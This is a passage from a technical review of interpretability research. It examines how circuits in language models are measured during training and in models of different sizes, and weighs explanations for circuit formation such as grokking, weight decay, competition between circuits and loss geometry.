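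To find out whether the circuit matters, Li and Subramani zero it and compare the damage with that from zeroing a random set:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

The necessity score here compares the effect of removing the circuit with that of removing a random set of components from outside it, which is supposed to have the same number of heads and MLP layers. If the intact model scores 90 per cent, and removing the random set leaves 75 and removing the circuit leaves 30, necessity is 50 per cent, because the 45-point difference is half the intact score. The necessity score for the agreement circuit did not correct for the damage that any ablation does.

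### Shared components in finished models

The table gives results for the two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B at the 50 per cent level. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse (%) | Average necessity (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
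|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4 | 11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 4.5 | 50 | 26.8 |

The circuits found with EAP-IG are not very specific to their tasks. For example, removing the addition circuit hurts addition barely more than removing the circuit for science questions does. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur across examples. Mean ablation gave similar results.

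Some of the high reuse follows from the length of the lists. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and the top 10 per cent of its components comes to 24. EAP-IG fills 20 to 24 of those places with MLP layers, depending on the task, so the lists for any two examples are almost certain to overlap. This also undermines the random control, because the addition circuit includes 24 of the 26 MLP layers, leaving only two for a random set that should contain 24.

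In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits. Fourteen are MLP layers and three are attention heads, one of which gives 76 per cent of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. When Li and Subramani split the circuits into shared and exclusive parts, removing the shared part usually did the most damage. Addition was the exception, since the components exclusive to its circuit accounted for 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent of accuracy on other tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found that circuits shared many components. Excluding those common to all its tasks at least halved the size of the circuits.

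When reuse is low, the components left out can still be important. On the two-name task in Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 learned features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

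### Ten checkpoints

For OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG with 500 examples per task and the stricter 95 per cent level. Eight of the ten checkpoints come from the main stage of pre-training, which covers about 4 trillion tokens. The other two come from a final stage with a falling learning rate, each after about 51 billion further tokens of curated data.

Within the first 32 billion tokens, reuse was between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the task. The model has 272 components, so each list contains about 27, of which roughly 12 to 18 recurred in nearly every example. Reuse then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, it was 19 to 26 per cent on the two-name task, 7 to 19 on addition, 0 to 15 on the colour and science questions, and 0 to 7 on Boolean logic. By the end of that stage, no component appeared in 95 per cent of the Boolean lists.

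The curated data raised reuse to between 30 and 33 per cent on the colour questions, where accuracy rose from 38 to 98 per cent, but lowered reuse to 7 per cent on the two-name task.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88.6 per cent for finished models, which was measured at the 50 per cent level. But average reuse in those models was 60.8 per cent at the 85 per cent level and 38.5 per cent at the 100 per cent level, so at the 95 per cent level it must lie in between. OLMo's reuse began around that range and was well below it for most of training.

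The meaning of the high early reuse is unclear. Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits from early checkpoints with poor task performance are generally not meaningful. A model that can't yet add may process every sum in much the same way, so the same components would score highest each time because they respond to the template. The decline on the two-name task is harder to dismiss, because the necessity results show that the model already had some skill at that task by 9 billion tokens.

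### Why reuse doesn't measure circuit size

Every example's list has about 27 components at every checkpoint, however many of them the model needs. Suppose each example at first depends on the same 20 components and later on only five. The other 22 places then go to components with tiny scores, which noise can reorder from one example to the next, so reuse would fall even though the effect had become concentrated in fewer components. Reuse would also fall if each example still needed 20 components but those components came to differ between examples, much as more and more heads in OLMo-7B came to serve individual facts.

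The task's circuit gets smaller as reuse falls, because fewer components qualify for it. But the total number of components used across all examples could be growing.

Reuse doesn't measure turnover either, since it compares examples at a single checkpoint. It could stay at 60 per cent while training replaced every component in the circuit. The 95 per cent cut-off also magnifies small shifts. If ten components went from appearing in 96 per cent of the lists to 94 per cent, reuse would drop by about 36 points. Li and Subramani report only cut-offs from 95 to 100 per cent for OLMo, so it isn't known how much of the decline would remain at a looser one.

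### Near-chance accuracy and random ablations

Necessity could show whether the recurring components matter, but it can't be interpreted for most tasks during most of OLMo's training. Before the curated data was introduced, accuracy was 2 per cent on addition and 27 per cent on the easy science questions, where guessing gives about 25 per cent, so ablation had little skill to remove. Dividing by the intact model's accuracy also magnifies small differences. At a baseline of 2 per cent, a difference of one percentage point becomes a necessity of 50 per cent.

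Random ablations are also very damaging in a model with only 272 components. After training on the curated data, OLMo answered 93 to 98 per cent of the colour questions correctly. Removing a circuit built from the top 30 per cent of components reduced this to between 28 and 30 per cent, while removing a matched random set reduced it to between 38 and 63 per cent. The drop from removing the circuit is therefore weaker evidence for the circuit than it appears on its own. For circuits built from the top 10 per cent, removing the random set did as much damage as removing the circuit.

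The clearest result comes from the two-name task. With lists of the top 30 per cent, the circuit's necessity stayed between 50 and 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then fell to between 9 and 13 per cent after training on the curated data. Necessity is a difference, so the drop could mean that the model relied less on the circuit or that random ablations became more harmful.

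### Variation with the sample, settings and wording

Some of the variation between examples comes from the scoring method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact patching effects for individual examples in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, so the most important edges would differ between examples even with perfect measurement. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the error from attribution patching grew during OLMo's training, measured reuse would fall without any change in how the model handled different examples.

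Méloux and colleagues then tested circuits based on averaged scores, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit with each resample. The resulting sets of edges had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

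The averages hide large differences between tasks and models. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, every sample gave the same circuit. On the two-name task, similarity was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but only 0.39 and 0.34 in the Llama models. Small circuits can exaggerate these differences, because replacing one of six edges lowers similarity from 1 to 0.71. In a separate test of settings, the circuits for the two-name task in one of the Llama models had 3 to 12 edges.

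The choice of settings can matter even more. In that Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found under seven combinations of settings with a median circuit. The lowest similarity was 0.09 on the greater-than task and 0.07 on the two-name task. They also collected 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small while varying several choices at once. Of the 464 edges that appeared at least once, only seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

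A change to EAP-IG's formula can reduce how much circuits vary between samples. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, even if most of the change happens where the gradient is small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 0, then by 0.1 while the gradient is 2. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, and the revised formula gives 0.2. Across samples of 1,000 examples, the revised method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

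Better scoring can't remove differences between circuits that come from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that two-name circuits cluster by the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and by more specific templates in Pythia-160M. Simple rewording may matter less. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the circuits found in Qwen2.5-7B before and after rewording one task's instructions had an edge overlap of 75 per cent, compared with 65 to 70 per cent between two halves of the same data and less than 5 per cent for random edges.

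Circuits with different edges can still implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the study of two-name templates didn't test whether a circuit found with one template also works on another. For OLMo, measuring reuse separately for each template would show whether the decline came from the model processing each sentence structure differently.

Resampling would also provide a baseline for comparing checkpoints. If two samples at the same checkpoint produce circuits with a similarity of 0.56, a similarity of 0.5 between two checkpoints is little evidence of turnover. The same concern applies to the Pythia circuits, since Tigges and colleagues used only 70 sentences for the two-name task.

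### Count and share in models of different sizes

Larger Pythia models tended to have circuits with more nodes, but a larger count doesn't show that an effect is less concentrated. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) gives both the node count and the share of the model that the circuit makes up. A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent.

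They trained four small models on Wikipedia text and also tested GPT-2 Small and Medium. In each finished model, they zeroed every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, and measured the effect on questions whose answer is an agent. The attention components here are therefore whole layers, not single heads.

| Model | Components needed for 80% of the total effect | All components | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
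| Tiny (0.4 million parameters) | 2.3 | 4 | 58 |
| Small (3.2 million) | 4.7 | 8 | 58 |
| Base (18.9 million) | 6.3 | 12 | 53 |
| Medium (57 million) | 7.3 | 16 | 46 |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 11.3 | 24 | 47 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 21.3 | 48 | 44 |

Griffiths and Musolesi see a shift from concentrated to distributed organisation. The count supports this, since examining most of the effect would mean looking at 21 components instead of two. But the falling share suggests the opposite, because the same 80 per cent comes from a smaller part of the model.

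Splitting every component into two equal halves would double the count and leave the share unchanged. Adding idle layers would lower the share without changing the count. For example, if five components contribute equally, four of them, or 80 per cent of the model, provide 80 per cent of the effect. With five idle components added, the count is still four but the share falls to 40 per cent. Neither measure accounts for backup components, because the researchers removed only one component at a time.

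Griffiths and Musolesi also removed neurons that respond selectively to agents. The score on agents fell by 8.3 points in Pythia-70M and 1.5 in Pythia-160M, then rose by 0.5 in Pythia-410M. Here the random controls worked well, changing the score by at most 0.4 points. The effect could weaken because larger models spread the role over more neurons, or because the selection takes at most 20 neurons per layer, which is a smaller share of a wider layer. Neurons selective for time showed the opposite trend in GPT-2, where removing them lowered the score on time by 0.5 points in the small model and 3.9 in the medium one.

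A model's number of components is fixed during a training run, so the count and share of components in a circuit always rise and fall together. The ambiguity arises only when comparing models of different sizes.

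## Competing explanations of how circuits form and change

Studies so far mostly describe how circuits change, and few test why. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how a circuit's parts depend on each other, pressure towards leaner solutions, competition between circuits, the training text, and the geometry of the loss. Most of the proofs and the cleanest experiments come from networks far smaller than a language model.

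### Parts that only work together

Neither of the induction circuit's two heads is much use alone, so training has little reason to strengthen either. Let δ be the strength of the previous-token attention and β the strength of the matching. If the circuit helps only through their product, the loss is

L = L₀ − cβδ

where L₀ is the loss without the circuit and c is a constant. When δ is 0.01, raising β by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0001c. When δ is 1, the same change lowers it by 0.01c, a hundred times as much. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly.

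If this explanation is right, the parts should have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This was the case in the grafting experiments for layer 0 and the six circuit heads in a small language model. The explanation also fits the narrow window of training in which Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning appear.

The product can't be the whole story, though. If β and δ both start at zero, the gradient is zero too, and nothing starts the process. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out what does. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. They then reduced the network to eight free numbers plus its position weights, and calculated the loss near the starting point:

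L ≈ L₀ − c₁β − c₂δ

The constants are small but positive. In these chains, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the one just before the current state, so attending to the previous state helps a little even without the second layer. Matching also helps a little, because a state that often follows the current one tends to have the current one somewhere before it. Both strengths grow slowly until they reach about 1, when the softmax sharpens the attention and the loss falls steeply.

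Gibson and colleagues tested this by redrawing the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the direct benefit of attending to the previous state. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Most of δ's early growth comes from the first layer's direct route to the output, which plays no part in the finished circuit.

The theory's predicted timing doesn't carry over to language models. For training on every position of a sequence, it predicts that the circuit takes about 2N/(log N)² steps to form, where N is the sequence length, so raising N from 256 to 1,024 would make it take about 2.6 times as long. In the formula that *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits to language models, the same increase cuts the number of steps by more than half. Gibson and colleagues confirmed their scaling only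 with a plain optimiser and simple relative positions, and acknowledge that more sophisticated methods add effects the theory doesn't capture.

### Gradual growth behind a sudden score

A score can also jump while the ability behind it improves steadily. For example, if a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, an increase in accuracy per token from 60 to 90 per cent raises accuracy on whole answers from 8 to 59 per cent. Using a threshold to count heads has the same effect, since a head just below the threshold counts as absent.

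*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, without assuming that it is sudden or that behaviour and internals change together. In the reduced Markov-chain model, β and δ grow gradually while the loss changes abruptly, so it is correct to describe the shift as either gradual or abrupt. In Pythia, the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads strengthened only as the induction heads formed, which gives no sign of a long hidden build-up.

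Neither idea explains why a working circuit changes later, as the agreement heads did in Pythia-1B. The dependence between a circuit's parts can explain why training completes the circuit, but not why it replaces a head that already works.

### Grokking, a worked example of replacement

One possible reason is that the early solution is temporary, and training gradually replaces it with a leaner one. The best-understood case comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). They trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them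 rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

The final network treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation. It scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cosines:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

In the main run, k takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If every weight is 1, the right answer scores 5, because each of its cosines is 1, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

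Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they looked for it earlier in training. They calculated a restricted loss, which keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output, and an excluded loss, which removes only those frequencies and tests the rest on the training pairs. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised and didn't use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the rotation circuit, yet the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the network was losing the memorised solution. The sudden improvement therefore came after the circuit had formed. Calculating either measure requires the final frequencies, however, so neither can be used to predict the improvement.

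The weight matrices also came to use fewer directions during the cleanup. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measured this in 29 runs. Each matrix used 27 to 53 directions 3,000 steps before generalisation began, 11 to 17 when it began and 9 to 14 another 3,000 steps later. In most of the matrices, the drop coincided with the removal of the memorising components.

### Weight decay and efficient circuits

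Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α ÷ 2) ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the norm (overall size) of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to produce certain logits and a generalising circuit needs 6. Their penalties are 50α and 18α, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even after the network gets every training example right. Grokking follows if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn.

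A memorising circuit has to store each extra training example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a circuit that follows a rule should not. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed both efficiency trends by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation circuit.

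They also found that grokking can be reversed. When they took a network that had learned the rule and kept training it on a small enough subset of the same pairs, its test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. Just above their estimate of this size, at least six of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83 per cent.

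Some of those runs improved in several steps separated by long plateaus. Varma and colleagues speculate that each step was a switch to a more efficient generalising circuit that had taken longer to learn. Such a switch resembles turnover in language models more closely than the original jump does, because one working circuit replaces another.

The main objection is that grokking can occur without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic while the norm of their weights rose continuously, so a falling norm isn't necessary. The efficiency argument could still hold, because it compares norms at equal logits, and weights can also grow just to make the network more confident in right answers. But something other than weight decay must favour the general solution in those runs. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete,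 and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar bias.

Yao and colleagues note the parallel between grokking and their agreement circuit, which kept shrinking after the model had learned the task. But the early solution in grokking fails on new examples, whereas the early agreement circuit already handled sentences outside the set used to find it. If efficiency explains the shrinking, training must be replacing one general circuit with a more efficient one. The change should also be more gradual than in grokking, because a sharp jump requires that no circuits of intermediate efficiency exist, and language models probably have many. Training the same small language model with different amounts of weight decay, and counting the agreement neurons in each version, would directly test whether efficiency is responsible.

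### Competition between memorising and generalising circuits

Gibson and colleagues studied a case where, unlike in grokking, the two circuits don't both fit the training data perfectly. They drew K Markov chains with ten states each and trained the network only on sequences from those chains. The network could generalise by estimating the chain's probabilities from the current sequence, or memorise by working out which of the K chains had produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities. Because memorising here means storing chains rather than sequences, it also works on new sequences from the K chains and fails only on new chains.

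Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. The researchers traced the circuit for each combination by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average.

| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP turns that average into a prediction |
| Generalise from pairs | An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
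| Memorise, using single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the MLPs combine that average with the current state to recall a stored chain |
| Memorise, using pairs | The first attention layer finds the previous state, the first MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the pairs, and the second MLP recalls a stored chain |

In the last circuit, the averaged pairs form a vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues moved this vector from a sequence from chain B into one from chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

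Every network began by generalising from single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then memorised, and with more, it formed an induction circuit. Between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, enough further training caused the network to stop using that circuit and memorise. Beyond 7,000, it apparently kept generalising.

The limit near 94 comes from a race. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction circuit takes about the same time regardless. Gibson and colleagues describe the output as a mixture of the two circuits' predictions:

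p = g·p₁ + (1 − g)·p₂

If g is 0.9, the first circuit's gradient is weighted by 0.9 and the second's by only 0.1. A circuit with a small early lead therefore learns faster and extends its lead, even if the other would eventually have been better. Near the limit, runs that differed only in random seed either formed an induction circuit fairly early or never formed one.

Two interventions support this. Slowing the growth of the previous-state attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation. Speeding up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain raised that number about tenfold.

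The upper limit on the number of chains seems to reflect capacity. The time before the network drops the induction circuit grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it is four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500. The limit of 7,000 is extrapolated from this trend, and a separate extrapolation gives about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten.

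The two pair-based strategies also share a component. Both need first-layer attention to the previous state, so a network that moves from generalising to memorising can keep the head that provides it and change only how the second layer uses that head's output.

This result seems to contradict grokking, where the general solution eventually replaces memorisation. The two cases differ in their training loss. On sequences from known chains, memorising predicts better than generalising because it needs fewer states to identify the pattern. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training pairs, so weight decay can determine which one the model ends up with. Varma and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues in which stored knowledge replaced induction heads without weight decay, but the heads remained strong with it.

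It is unknown whether language models go through a similar switch. Xu found that induction skill in Pythia 1B and OLMoE declined during training, which would fit a partial move from copying to stored knowledge. But those tests used random tokens, and nobody traced a competing circuit. Natural text is also far more varied than a few thousand chains with ten states each, which may be why induction heads last.

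### What the training text rewards

Some explanations start from properties of the data, such as the number of chains. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which Varma and colleagues compare with their own, treats a network's abilities as many separate algorithms. It predicts that larger networks learn more of these algorithms and that the most frequently useful ones are learned first. Suppose two skills each reduce the loss by 1 nat whenever they apply, but one applies to 1 in 100 tokens and the other to 1 in 10,000. Learning the common skill lowers the average loss by 0.01 nats and learning the rare one lowers it by 0.0001, so the training signal for the common skill is a hundred times as strong. The quantization model also shows how many abrupt steps can add up to a smooth overall loss curve, because each step contributes so little.

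Tigges and colleagues' finding that heads of the same type appeared at similar points in Pythia models of different sizes fits this explanation, but it is only a correlation in models that share their training data. Changing the data is a stronger test. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a small transformer to label a sentence using labelled examples in its prompt, and looked for a gate, a part that lets the network copy a label from the prompt only when labels recur there. The gate formed only when the training data penalised copying in prompts where every label was unique. So besides how often a pattern occurs, it matters that the training data include cases the model predicts worse without the circuit.

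In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the training data for a real language model. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens from the same starting weights, but for one model they moved selected sequences into the first 1.2 billion tokens. They chose these sequences with *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a method already used to speed up the formation of induction heads in small Pythia models. They used it to estimate how strongly each sequence trains the attention that matches the current token with an earlier copy. Sequences that train both the previous-token step and the matching came first, followed by sequences chosen for matching alone.

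Matching developed earlier in the reordered model, and the benefit outlasted the selected text.

| Text | Perplexity, ordinary order | Perplexity, selected text first | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation text, 100 billion tokens | 12.558 | 12.503 | 0.4 |
| Chinese web pages | 21.699 | 21.388 | 1.4 |
| English web pages | 16.989 | 16.936 | 0.3 |
| Books | 15.423 | 15.380 | 0.3 |
| Code | 2.492 | 2.488 | 0.2 |

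The reordered model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens, 18 billion fewer than the ordinary model took. That saving corresponds to a small improvement in perplexity, because the curves were nearly flat by then and the ordinary model improved by only 0.4 per cent over its last 18 billion tokens. The advantage was larger earlier in training, at 1.0 to 1.6 per cent in three pairs of runs that stopped at 3 billion tokens. The grafted circuit's head start shrank in a similar way. Only one pair of models was trained for 100 billion tokens, so a difference of 0.4 per cent could be partly due to chance.

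It is also unclear how much of the final gain comes from the circuit. The largest reduction was on Chinese web pages and the smallest on code, although code is full of repetition that an induction circuit could use. The selected sequences might have helped for other reasons.

Two controls support a role for circuit formation. In one, examples selected using scores from a model whose circuit was still forming lowered perplexity after 1.2 billion tokens by a further 2.6 per cent compared with examples selected using a finished model's scores. In the other, Chen and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on the same selected text in three orders. Teaching the joint examples before the matching examples gave a perplexity of 7.669, compared with 7.687 when they were mixed and 7.702 in the reverse order. On web text, however, the ranking was reversed. Each comparison used a single run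 per condition.

The study also found that none of the heads that scored highest for matching early in training were among the highest at the end. The frequency of patterns in the text can't easily explain such late changes, because the mix of text stays much the same for most of training while the heads keep changing.

### The geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory links these stages to the shape of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. It measures a solution's degeneracy with the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

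With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can change freely, so the region is a strip with an area proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that many changes to its weights make no difference.

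For Bayesian learning, which averages over all plausible weights, the theory compares solutions by

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and a lower F is better. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores 5,192 and the complex one 5,461. With 100,000, the scores are 51,115 and 50,576, so the complex solution takes over. This predicts development in stages, from simple circuits to more complex ones. But ordinary training follows a single path through the landscape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it behaves in the same way.

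Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used a related measure, susceptibility, to follow the induction circuit. They make small random changes to one head's weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low, and check which tokens suffer when the overall loss rises:

χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

ΔL is the rise in overall loss from changing that head, ℓ is the loss on one particular token, and Cov is the covariance. Suppose there are two equally likely changes. One leaves everything as it was, and the other raises the overall loss by 0.2 and the token's loss by 0.7, which is 0.5 more. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, so χ is −0.025. A negative χ means the head helps predict the token, and a positive χ means it hinders that prediction. Susceptibility also approximates how fast the head's learning coefficient would change if the token became more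 common in that context.

Wang and colleagues studied a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. They gave every token 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and used these to project the tokens onto a two-dimensional map at four points in training. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase were mixed with the rest at step 9,000 but had largely separated from them by step 17,500. The heads of the known induction circuit stood out along the direction of this separation in all four training runs.

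The average susceptibility of these tokens began to change around step 2,000 and changed rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Earlier research on the same model found that the connection between its previous-token and induction heads also strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, but most of the change in the induction heads' attention came after step 9,000. The parts of the circuit were therefore developing well before the behaviour was obvious.

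The map also unexpectedly showed a group of space characters arranged by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the model counts spaces, perhaps using many heads at once, but the mechanism is unknown.

These results show that susceptibilities can detect a circuit as it forms, but not that the landscape's geometry causes it to form. Wang and colleagues present the link between geometry and circuit formation as a conjecture. The direction that separates repeated phrases also accounts for little of the variation. Even among the tokens that complete such phrases, its share rose only from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Nobody knows yet whether such maps would be useful for a much larger model.

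### What the first gradients teach

The start of training is simple enough to calculate. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied transformers without MLP layers whose weights start very close to zero. They proved that the largest terms in the early gradients depend only on simple statistics of the training text. If τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then after many small steps

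output weights ≈ τB

value weights ≈ ½τ²ΦᵀBᵀ

attention weights ≈ ⅛τ⁴Q

B records how often each token directly follows another, relative to an even spread. Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token, such as "pond" before "fish". Q combines B and Φ with a third statistic, which treats tokens as interchangeable if similar words come before them, as with "happy" and "sad". Q measures how useful one token is for predicting what comes after another.

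When τ doubles, the output weights double, the value weights grow fourfold and the attention weights sixteenfold. Attention starts slowest because attending to particular tokens doesn't improve predictions until the value and output weights can use the information from those tokens. The same dependence between parts delays the induction circuit, but here it follows from a proof for ordinary text.

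The proof covers only a short initial period of training, but in a three-layer model trained on children's stories, the predicted weights matched the actual weights for much longer. With a fairly high learning rate, their cosine similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100.

Pythia-1.4B has MLP layers and many heads per layer, so Im and colleagues couldn't compare weights directly. Instead, they compared the relationships between tokens in the model with those the formulas predict. Early in training, the two agreed closely in almost every layer. The model then drifted from the predictions, starting in the earlier layers. Heads began to differ from each other soonest in the middle layer they examined.

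Under the theorem, every layer starts with the same features, so it describes the state that circuits develop from, not the circuits themselves. Those shared features could be why coupling in Richard Wang's map was so broad early in training.

### Which explanations can be true together

The evidence behind these ideas differs in kind as well as in strength.

| Explanation | Proved or derived | Shown in small models | Tested in language models |
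|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that need each other | Early growth rates in a reduced transformer | Growth changes as predicted when the data change | Grafted parts are worth more together |
| Replacement by efficient circuits | Behaviour of a two-circuit toy model | Grokking and its reversal on arithmetic | Agreement circuits shrink, but the role of weight decay is untested |
| Competition between circuits | How a mixture favours the leading circuit | Speeding up or slowing down one circuit changes which one wins | No direct test |
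| Training data | None | A gate forms only if the data require it | Reordered text speeds up matching |
| Loss geometry | Results for Bayesian learning | Susceptibilities pick out the induction heads | No direct test |
| First gradients | Early weights without MLP layers | Close match on children's stories | Early match in Pythia-1.4B |

Most of these explanations answer different questions. The data determine how strongly training pushes towards a skill, while the dependence between a circuit's parts determines whether the skill then improves slowly or suddenly. Chen and colleagues relied on both when they chose examples for the matching step and taught its prerequisite first. Loss geometry doesn't really compete with either explanation, since changes in data and circuits also change the shape of the loss around the current weights.

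The explanations disagree more about what happens after a model has learned a skill. If weight decay favours efficient circuits, later changes should move towards solutions that need smaller weights. If heads merely drift while others compensate, the heads that perform the skill should change without any such trend. If mechanisms compete, the model may instead lose a general circuit because stored knowledge predicts its training text better.

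The efficiency account best fits the agreement neurons, because their number fell in most runs. The agreement heads moved between layers in no consistent direction, which looks more like drift. Both changes happened in the same models, so a single explanation may not cover every part of a circuit.
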